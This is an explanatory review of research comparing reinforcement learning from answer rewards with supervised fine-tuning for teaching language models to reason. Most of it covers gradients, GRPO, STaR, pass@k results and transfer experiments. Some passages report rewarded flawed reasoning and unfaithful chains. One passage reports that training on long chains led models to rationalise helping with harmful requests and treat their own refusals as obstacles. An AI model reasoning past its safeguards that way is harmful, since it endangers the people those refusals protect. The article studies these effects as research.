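Reinforcement learning can teach reasoning from the same answers used in answer-only fine-tuning because it also trains the steps that the model writes before its answer. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, and when an attempt ends in the right answer, training makes every step of that attempt more likely. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Most of the gain from ordinary training seems to come from using existing abilities more reliably, though some experiments suggest that models can also learn to combine skills in new ways.

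### Two objectives for one label

Answer-only fine-tuning maximises log p(y | x), with nothing written between the question x and the answer y. The alternative lets the model write a chain of thought, z, which the training data doesn't contain. Many chains can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, maximise the logarithm of that sum:

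log Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

There are far too many possible chains to compute this directly, but its gradient has a simple form. Suppose the answer is whatever the chain ends with. Then p(y | x, z) is 1 for a chain that ends correctly and 0 for any other, and the sum is just P, the probability that a chain sampled from the model ends correctly:

P = Σ_correct p(z | x)

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

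∇P = Σ_correct p(z | x) · ∇log p(z | x)

Dividing by P gives the gradient of log P:

∇log P = Σ_correct [p(z | x) / P] · ∇log p(z | x)

The fraction in brackets is how often z comes up among the model's correct chains. The gradient is therefore an average of ∇log p(z | x) over correct chains, and each term is the gradient that step-by-step fine-tuning would use if z were its target. In effect, the model is trained on those of its own worked solutions that reach the labelled answer.

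Standard reinforcement learning maximises P instead of log P. Since ∇P = P · ∇log P, the two gradients point in the same direction on any one question, but maximising P gives less weight to questions the model rarely solves.

A model trained on chains also starts much closer to the procedure it has to learn, because a pretrained model can already write "4 × 12 = 48" token by token. Training only has to make it do so more often, whereas supervised training on final answers has to fit the whole calculation into a single pass. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) makes the general point that an unobserved chain is useful when it breaks one hard prediction into several easier ones.

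### Eight attempts at the pens problem

Training can't average over every correct chain, so it samples a few. Suppose the model attempts the pens problem eight times, rounding down to whole packs, and two attempts are right.

| Chain | Attempts | Reward | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 8 = 40, 40 ÷ 5 = 8 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 + 8 = 56, 56 ÷ 5 = 11 | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
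| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 ÷ 5 = 9 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 8 = 38, 38 ÷ 5 = 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The simplest method, REINFORCE, sums ∇log p(z | x) over the two correct chains and leaves out the other six. Every token in the correct chains, including the intermediate results, gets the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing this sum by eight, the number of attempts, estimates the gradient of P. Dividing it by two, the number of successes, approximates the gradient of log P, and the approximation improves with more attempts.

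Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common method today, also uses the failed attempts. It subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. All eight attempts begin with "4 × 12 =". The next token, 48, appears in two successes and five failures, so its adjusted rewards add up to about +0.6. At the next operation, the totals are +3.5 for the minus sign, −1.7 for the plus sign and −1.2 for the division sign. The training signal is therefore strongest where the right and wrong attempts diverge, although nobody has marked that step as important.

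The choice of objective also changes how much each question counts. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), REINFORCE maximises P, while GRPO maximises something close to arcsin √P. This table shows how strongly each objective weights ∇P:

| Share of attempts that succeed | P | GRPO | log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
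| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

### When no attempt succeeds

If all eight attempts at a question fail, REINFORCE has no rewarded attempt to learn from. GRPO learns nothing either, because every reward equals the average and every attempt gets zero weight. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest questions, which the model most needs to learn from, therefore contribute nothing. All eight attempts fail about 10% of the time if the model succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, and 92% of the time if it succeeds on one in a hundred.

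Answer-only fine-tuning can teach a model an answer it would never have guessed, such as that selenium causes blind staggers, because the loss is largest when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Reinforcement learning can't teach the fact this way, since it can't reinforce an answer the model never produces.

### STaR and its successors

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known early version of this approach, the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*). They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, and a prompt with a few worked examples. The model wrote a chain of reasoning for each training question, and they kept only the chains that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on those chains, used the new model to write another set, and repeated the process.

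For questions that the model got wrong, STaR put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for a chain of reasoning that led to it. STaR removed the hint before training. This gave the model some practice on questions it couldn't yet solve.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" compared STaR with fine-tuning the same model on answers alone. It used two tasks, CommonsenseQA, which is a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and addition of numbers with one to five digits.

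| Test | Answers only | STaR |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Addition | 76.3% | 89.5% |

On GSM8K, STaR did better even though it trained on only 29% of the questions, those for which it had found a chain that ended correctly. These tests are all in-distribution, but STaR also showed some sign of transfer to longer problems. After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training set, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen in training.

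STaR doesn't always beat answer-only training. Phan and colleagues compared the two on Google's PaLM 2, training a set of vectors placed before the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. On GSM8K, answer-only training scored 19.4% and STaR 53.5%. But on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, most with only 150 training questions, answer-only training scored 70.4% and STaR 62.0%. STaR seems to have made the model memorise one set of chains and left out questions for which it had none. Phan and colleagues' method, which keeps sampling new chains and aims to maximise log P, scored 72.8% on those tasks and 74.7% on GSM8K.

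RLVR has since replaced STaR as the usual method. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to training reasoning models, with GRPO as its standard algorithm. The main changes are that the model writes new chains throughout training and that training makes the steps in failed chains less likely. AlphaMed's training on medical answer letters works this way.

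### What the proofs require

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest theory of how a reward for final answers can produce a step-by-step procedure. In its task, the model sees the links of two separate paths in any order, such as 3→7, 9→2, 7→5 and 2→4, followed by a starting point, such as 3. It must name the end of the path that contains the starting point, which here is 5. The reward is 1 if the first endpoint the model writes is correct and 0 otherwise.

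Under the same assumption as for the A₅ task, no model of fixed depth can solve every version of this task in one pass. A one-layer model can solve it by writing the points on the path one at a time. It could also earn almost full reward by writing a path that wanders back and forth until it reaches the end, but Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads the model to write the direct route.

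The proof depends on having some easy training questions, which start within a few steps of the end of the path. If each path has n points and a fixed share c of the training questions are easy, then after a training time on the order of n²/(cε²), the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any point on the path, including points much further from the end. If every training question instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the path away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

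This is because the model's first attempts are close to random. On a long route, it will almost certainly jump to the other path at some point, and then it is equally likely to finish at either end, so a slightly better step barely changes its chance of a reward. Close to the end, though, one good step often earns the reward. The model uses the same weights for every step, so what it learns there works along the whole path.

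The theorem covers a one-layer model with simplified attention and exact gradients, and it applies only if the model is already more likely to step forward than back. To test the idea on a real language model, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations, with a reward for the final answer and its format. They then tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

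| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row shows transfer to harder problems, since the model never trained on anything above level 10. But training only on very easy problems failed, so the real model needed a wider range of problems than the theorem suggests.

A reward for the final answer isn't always enough, even when the model can write steps. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove this for parity in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. A one-layer transformer combines the relevant bits two at a time and writes down each result. If every written step earns its own reward, the model can learn the whole chain in one update.

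SFT on correct chains can also do it in one update if the model sees the correct earlier steps while it learns each later one. If the model has to build on its own earlier steps, it needs one update per step, because the labels for later steps make sense only once the earlier steps are right.

When only the final answer is rewarded, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden positions has an average squared size of at most M/2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits and M limits how strongly the weights can affect the output. For 100 bits, this signal is as small as it is in answer-only training, and too small to learn from. Without any information about which positions matter, the model gets the final bit right half the time whatever it writes, so good steps receive no more reward on average than bad ones.

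The two results are consistent. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model starts with a slight tendency towards the right step and is trained on questions where that tendency leads to correct answers. Pretraining gives a language model similar tendencies in arithmetic, but may not do so in an unfamiliar task.

### Right answers from wrong chains

In the pens problem, an attempt that just copied the number of broken pens would earn full reward, and training would make copying more likely. Using varied questions helps correct this, because copying gives the wrong answer on most of them.

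Multiple-choice questions make this problem much worse. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 10% of its chains and guesses in the rest. With four options, about 69% of the rewarded chains are lucky guesses. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, the figure is about 1%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends more options and more plausible wrong ones, so that flawed reasoning leads to the right option less often.

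*FAPO* (2025) reports that flawed chains speed up learning early on, when the model can't yet produce a fully correct solution, but may hold the model back later by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues saw more serious damage on addition problems. When they sampled with more randomness to get more right answers, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

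A chain can also have no effect on the answer, as when the model in *Med-RLVR* gave its answer first. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by cutting chains short, as Lobo and colleagues did. It concludes that rewarding the final answer doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the chain or that the chain is easy to check.

### New ability or better reliability?

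The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new ability mostly concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@256.

In mathematics, programming and questions about images, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the trained models were ahead at small k, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses didn't explain the result, because 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that a base model solved had at least one correct chain of reasoning.

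In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) shows that this evidence was weaker than it looked. Yang re-tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and looked for statistical support for both an early lead and a later loss. Only one model passed, narrowly, and none did after correcting for the number of models tested. Length limits also distorted the comparison. When replies were limited to 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

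On 1,060 new competition problems with a much higher limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

Yang also found that training affects equally hard problems very differently. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Accuracy on hard problems rose on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. So the loss at large k comes from a small group of problems, not from a general decline on hard ones.

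Some of that loss may be avoidable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained two Qwen3 base models with an objective close to log P and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. Success over many attempts improved on the base model in seven of the eight comparisons, whereas GRPO's performance relative to the base model declined at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss at pass@k, but the Qwen3 results suggest that the overall loss can be small.

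In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026), Bangera and Gupta looked for changes that reinforcement learning made inside a model with 1 billion parameters. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained probes to detect them from its activations. The probes worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, while the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They conclude that the training improved the model's output without changing its reasoning.

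This is fairly weak support for that side because the accuracy gain was small, the first checkpoint came after training had already started, and a model could learn new ways to solve problems without getting better at representing mistakes. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is only three more problems out of 128.

The best evidence for new ability comes from tasks that combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the number game Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with new structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to problems made by joining two others. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on problems made from three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems.

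*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single skills with training on tasks that combine them. Only the combined tasks reliably taught models to put the skills together. These studies show real transfer, but higher average accuracy doesn't rule out that the base model could already solve the same problems given hundreds of attempts.

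Cai and colleagues tested that more directly, using five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then added a small amount of SFT on a teacher's written solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, followed by more reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. The teacher's solutions had made some successes possible, and reinforcement learning could then build on them.

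*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It finds that models rely heavily on features they already have, so they improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but the model then forgets some easy ones. If the test problems resemble the training set, that forgetting can hide the new successes. The model forgets less on other kinds of problems, so pass@k can rise there.

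## Is the cause the missing steps or supervised fine-tuning itself?

Missing steps and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) itself both matter, but for different failures. Missing steps explain most of a fine-tuned model's trouble with harder versions of its training problems, because SFT on written steps closes most or all of the gap to reinforcement learning there. The model's trouble with reworded instructions, other subjects and forgotten skills depends more on the quality and variety of the training text, the length of training and the strength of the starting model. The SFT loss itself may add to the problem, but the evidence for that is weaker. Written steps don't guarantee transfer, since two sets of correct reasoning steps can produce very different models.

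### Separating the two explanations

RLVR differs from answer-only fine-tuning in two ways. The model writes steps before its answer, and it learns from its own text instead of someone else's. Either difference could explain why a model does better after RLVR.

Four studies help to separate the effect of missing steps from the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on short answers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of that work and added written steps. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on another model's reasoning chains with reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues looked for the conditions under which SFT on such chains transfers. The table below sorts these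 studies and some earlier experiments by what the models trained on.

| | Text written by others | Text written by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| **No steps** | SFT in *Med-RLVR*; answer-only SFT in Ali and Hossain, Chu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in Chu and colleagues |
| **Steps** | SFT on chains in Ali and Hossain, Lin and colleagues, Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in *Med-RLVR*, Lin and colleagues and Huan and colleagues; self-distillation in Shenfeld and colleagues |

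A comparison isolates one cause only if it stays within a row or a column, and *Med-RLVR* moves diagonally. Even the cleaner comparisons change something else as well:

| Comparison | Steps change? | Writer changes? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Med-RLVR*, SFT and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Failed attempts also affect training |
| Ali and Hossain, answers and steps | Yes | No | Amount written at test time |
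| Chu and colleagues, SFT and reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Feedback and repeated attempts |
| Lin and colleagues, answers and chains | Yes | No | Chains come from a model trained by reinforcement learning |
| Huan and colleagues, SFT and reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Failed attempts also affect training |

### What the "SFT memorizes" result measured

Chu and colleagues used a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, but the test required directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

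They gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. These are the results under the new rules, as the share of card problems solved and the share of correct single moves in navigation:

| Task | Initial model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
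| Cards, shown in an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The SFT targets contained almost no reasoning. For the cards 2, 3, 4 and king, with the king counted as 10, the target listed the cards, their values and a finished formula, such as 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 = 24. It left out the search, though people usually try several combinations before they find one that works. If the king counts as 13 instead, that formula fails and the model needs a new one, such as 13 + 4 × 2 + 3. The navigation targets included a little more reasoning, naming the current landmark and instruction before the move.

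So the experiment shows that SFT on short answers under a single fixed rule can transfer badly. It doesn't test SFT on written reasoning.

The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the same kind of short answer, so written steps can't explain its lead. But a program flagged its wrong answers, and it could try a card problem up to five times with its earlier attempts still in view, which let it spread a search over several replies. The SFT data lacked this help. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, the gain under the new card rule was 0.5 points with one attempt, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten.

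"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" also tests SFT on prompts that include failed attempts and the program's feedback. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and the paper concludes that SFT itself is the problem, not the data. That conclusion goes too far, because the new examples still left out the search and used only one rule for the face cards.

### Adding steps and varying the prompts

Lin and colleagues tested both omissions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' card examples, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some pushes can't be undone, so the player has to plan ahead. In the answer-only version of Sokoban, each target was a single move.

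To vary the prompts, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words defined in each prompt, and changed the values of the face cards between examples. To add steps, they used chains from Qwen3-8B after training it on each task with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 replies per question and kept the correct ones. The reinforcement learning models in the tables were first trained briefly on these chains.

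Each cell gives Qwen's score and then Llama's. All Sokoban training used a small grid with one box.

| Sokoban training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 98%, 92% | 0%, 0% | 35%, 30% | 19%, 8% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91%, 91% | 89%, 91% | 33%, 18% | 9%, 12% |
| Steps | 100%, 99% | 80%, 43% | 57%, 58% | 28%, 24% |
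| Steps, varied prompts | 100%, 99% | 98%, 95% | 58%, 58% | 40%, 30% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90%, 43% | 69%, 28% | 36%, 5% | 10%, 2% |

| Card game training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 61%, 71% | 23%, 0% | 6%, 0% | 2%, 2% | 0%, 1% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 78%, 82% | 71%, 64% | 7%, 6% | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% |
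| Steps | 95%, 96% | 90%, 91% | 86%, 86% | 80%, 80% | 26%, 18% |
| Steps, varied prompts | 96%, 97% | 93%, 93% | 89%, 89% | 84%, 82% | 29%, 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93%, 92% | 80%, 87% | 80%, 76% | 69%, 65% | 22%, 37% |

The answer-only models that scored zero with renamed moves could still solve the puzzles, but they kept using the old names. Lin and colleagues showed this with a test in which the prompt specified the numbers 1 to 4 but the scoring still accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". The models scored 93% and 90%. The instructions had never changed in training, so the models never had to learn to follow new ones.

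Varied prompts fixed this without any written steps, but they didn't help with two-box puzzles, where the model has to plan further ahead.

The card game separates the two problems even more clearly. Models trained on varied prompts learned to count a face card as 5, but they still failed when face cards counted as 11 to 13, which requires arithmetic with numbers they hadn't practised. Adding reasoning steps raised accuracy on that test from 6% or less to 86%.

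This was also the out-of-distribution rule in Chu and colleagues' experiment, where reinforcement learning without written steps reached 15%. Lin and colleagues' reinforcement learning models, which wrote steps, reached 80% and 76%. The two teams used different models and training, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the large difference suggests that written steps help reinforcement learning as much as they help SFT.

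This is good evidence that SFT can transfer. It is weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the chains came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The chain data, unlike the answer data, could also contain several solutions to each question. The Sokoban comparison used a weak baseline, since the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved just 43% of the original puzzles. Its reward depended on matching one expert move, even where another might have worked.

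### From mathematics to other subjects

The card and puzzle experiments tested harder versions of the training task. Huan and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics alone helps with other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base either by SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, generated with thinking mode on or off, or by reinforcement learning on the final answers. The tests below cover competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), medical questions (HeadQA) and precise instruction following (IFEval).

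| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | HeadQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 42.6% | 29.7% | 37.6% | 69.2% |
| SFT, thinking on | 52.0% | 55.9% | 21.9% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| SFT, thinking off | 16.0% | 48.7% | 23.5% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 57.7% | 40.6% | 40.2% | 70.0% |

SFT with thinking on was nearly as good as reinforcement learning on mathematics and science. But it lost 8 points on programming and 27 on following instructions, while reinforcement learning lost nothing on these tests. Missing steps can't explain these losses, because the SFT data included the steps.

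Some of the loss may have come from formatting. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented facts, accuracy dropped from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so the scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most replies.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to drift. They measured how far training shifted the models' internal activations and found that reinforcement learning shifted them least. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for SFT with thinking on. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the SFT model did far worse, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation. Their other measure, the change in the models' token probabilities, does show a clear advantage for reinforcement learning.

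### Longer training and better data

Ren and colleagues used the same base model and teacher, with 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass over the data, they got a similar result, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, and then continued training.

Over eight passes through the training data, scores on several other subjects fell at first, recovered, and ended above the base model's. Replies grew very long while scores were low and shortened as scores improved. A researcher who stopped training during the dip would conclude that supervised fine-tuning doesn't transfer.

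The next table shows how much the result depends on the training text and the number of passes. The runs in the first three SFT rows all used long mathematics chains and 640 weight updates, but the eight-pass run on 20,480 problems used larger batches.

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,480 problems, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
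| About 2,500 problems, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,480 problems, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Short solutions from the same teacher, eight passes | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions of mixed quality, eight passes | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long chains for the Countdown number game, eight passes | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

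Training repeatedly on a small set worked better than training once on a large one. The short solutions were the summaries at the end of the long chains, without the exploration before them. They still contained steps, but training on them raised AIME scores by only about 2 points, compared with 51 for the full chains.

Countdown requires only simple arithmetic, yet training on its reasoning chains improved scores in competition mathematics, science and programming. The chains contain no facts about those subjects, so models probably transferred a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back.

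A weak model may not be able to use that. Training on Countdown raised InternLM2.5-20B's score on the MATH selection only from 53.7% to 54.5%. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the mathematics chains, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, improved broadly, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse. The smallest model kept writing long replies, as if it had copied the length of the chains without the method.

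Longer training has its own limits. Sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered scores across subjects, including mathematics.

Training on long mathematics chains also made the models less safe. They complied with more harmful requests than before, and with many more than after training on the short solutions. The models often produced justifications for helping, such as that a request was "for educational purposes". A rule-based search found this kind of reasoning in 67.3% of replies after training on long chains, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learns to keep looking for ways past obstacles, and then treats its own refusal as another one.

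### Is the SFT loss itself at fault?

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that SFT contains a hidden reward that limits how well it generalises. One can see where such a reward comes from by rewriting the gradient. For a target text z, SFT follows

∇log p(z | x)

Reinforcement learning would follow the same gradient, on average, if it sampled replies from the model and gave this reward:

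r = 1 / p(z | x) for an exact copy of z, and 0 for anything else

A target with a probability of one in a thousand therefore gets a reward of 1,000, while a correct solution with different wording gets 0. In RLVR, both would get 1. SFT thus pushes the model hardest towards text to which it gives a low probability, whether the text is unlikely because of a new idea or because of its style. Wu and colleagues reweight the loss to make the updates more stable.

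The argument is mathematically sound, but it can't explain most of the results above. Answer-only and step-by-step fine-tuning use the same loss, yet in the card game the answer-only model solved 2% of problems with unfamiliar numbers and the step-by-step model solved 80%. Ren and colleagues also point out that Wu and colleagues trained on solutions of uneven quality. In their own experiment, training on human solutions of that kind lowered scores in every subject in the table, while training on good reasoning chains with the same loss raised them.

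Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to far more solutions, since it samples many for each question. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning and found that it then generalised much better. When they matched the total number of attempts used to produce the data, SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and better with a mixture of data sources. They attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which a small dataset tends to miss.

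Other direct comparisons support the same conclusion. Using the same base model, questions and number of updates for both methods, Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long chains beat GRPO on all five of their reasoning benchmarks. Results on other tests were mixed, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models that process images as well as text, SFT overtakes reinforcement learning on out-of-distribution tests once the training examples are filtered by difficulty, because hard examples had caused much of SFT's poor generalization.

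### When correct steps don't transfer

If steps were all that mattered, any set of correct chains should work about equally well. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, tested this with about 500,000 mathematics problems. They collected one set of solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and another from gpt-oss-120b, kept only those with correct answers, and fine-tuned four models on each. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

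| Model | DeepSeek-R1 chains | gpt-oss-120b chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The DeepSeek chains were easier to learn, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, but they produced worse models. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on reply length closed the gap.

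Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changes direction more often than gpt-oss-120b. About 33% of its steps proposed a new idea, compared with 23% for gpt-oss-120b, and it often dropped an idea before working it out. The fine-tuned models learned to do the same. Deleting a random 10% of the steps from each chain had little effect on models trained on the DeepSeek data but clearly hurt those trained on the gpt-oss data, which suggests that many of the DeepSeek steps were unnecessary.

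Qwen3-8B gained 2.2 points when it trained on only the half of the DeepSeek chains with the fewest signs of branching. Training it without the longest chains lowered its score, so length wasn't the problem. But the 2.2-point gain is less than half of the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers, so something else about the chains must matter too. Wording is one candidate, since Chandra and colleagues found that just rephrasing human solutions could make them better training data.

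Training on steps can also fail when the problem changes form. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models wrote down the result of each operation.

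The models reproduced the whole chain correctly for 100% of the combinations seen in training, but for only 0.01% of new combinations of the same operations. One model was trained on every pairing except two moves in a row. For APPLE, the correct chain is PPLEA, then PLEAP. The model got the first result right every time, but almost never the second. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to copying the closest pattern from training, which here would be a move followed by a letter change.

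The reverse also happened when a model trained to change the letters and then move them was asked to do these in the opposite order. It always got the right answer, but its written steps were always wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could keep using the order it knew.

Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and sometimes added or dropped letters to reach four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed, and a single stray token in the question lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

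Their conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage is too broad, however. Training on only three pairings gives a model little evidence that the operations are separate. Adding examples of the new combination, about 0.015% of the data, was enough for the model to generalise quickly. Liang and colleagues' model learned to write steps on three-step problems and then solved most nine-step ones. Learning to write steps can therefore help with longer problems, but the training data has to make the general rule easier to learn than the particular pattern.

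### Learning examples instead of rules

Worked solutions show a rule in use without stating when it applies. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to triangles with different angles. The theorem applies only if one angle is 90°, but the models leaned towards "yes" when the question merely contained the words "right angle".

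They then fine-tuned models either on worked solutions or on the theorems behind those solutions. The theorem data stated each rule's conditions, explained how to match its terms to a problem, and gave counterexamples. These are the scores on a 500-problem selection from MATH and on GSM1K, a set of simpler arithmetic problems:

| Model | MATH: untuned | Solutions | Theorems | GSM1K: untuned | Solutions | Theorems |
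|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 73.9% | 64.2% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 41.4% |

Training on solutions lowered five of the six scores, while training on theorems raised all six. Peng and colleagues conclude that memorising isn't the problem as long as the model memorises rules rather than examples. But the theorem data also added information that ordinary solutions rarely include, such as conditions and counterexamples. The style or quality of the solutions may also have hurt performance, as it did with the human solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

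### Why more steps can make things worse at first

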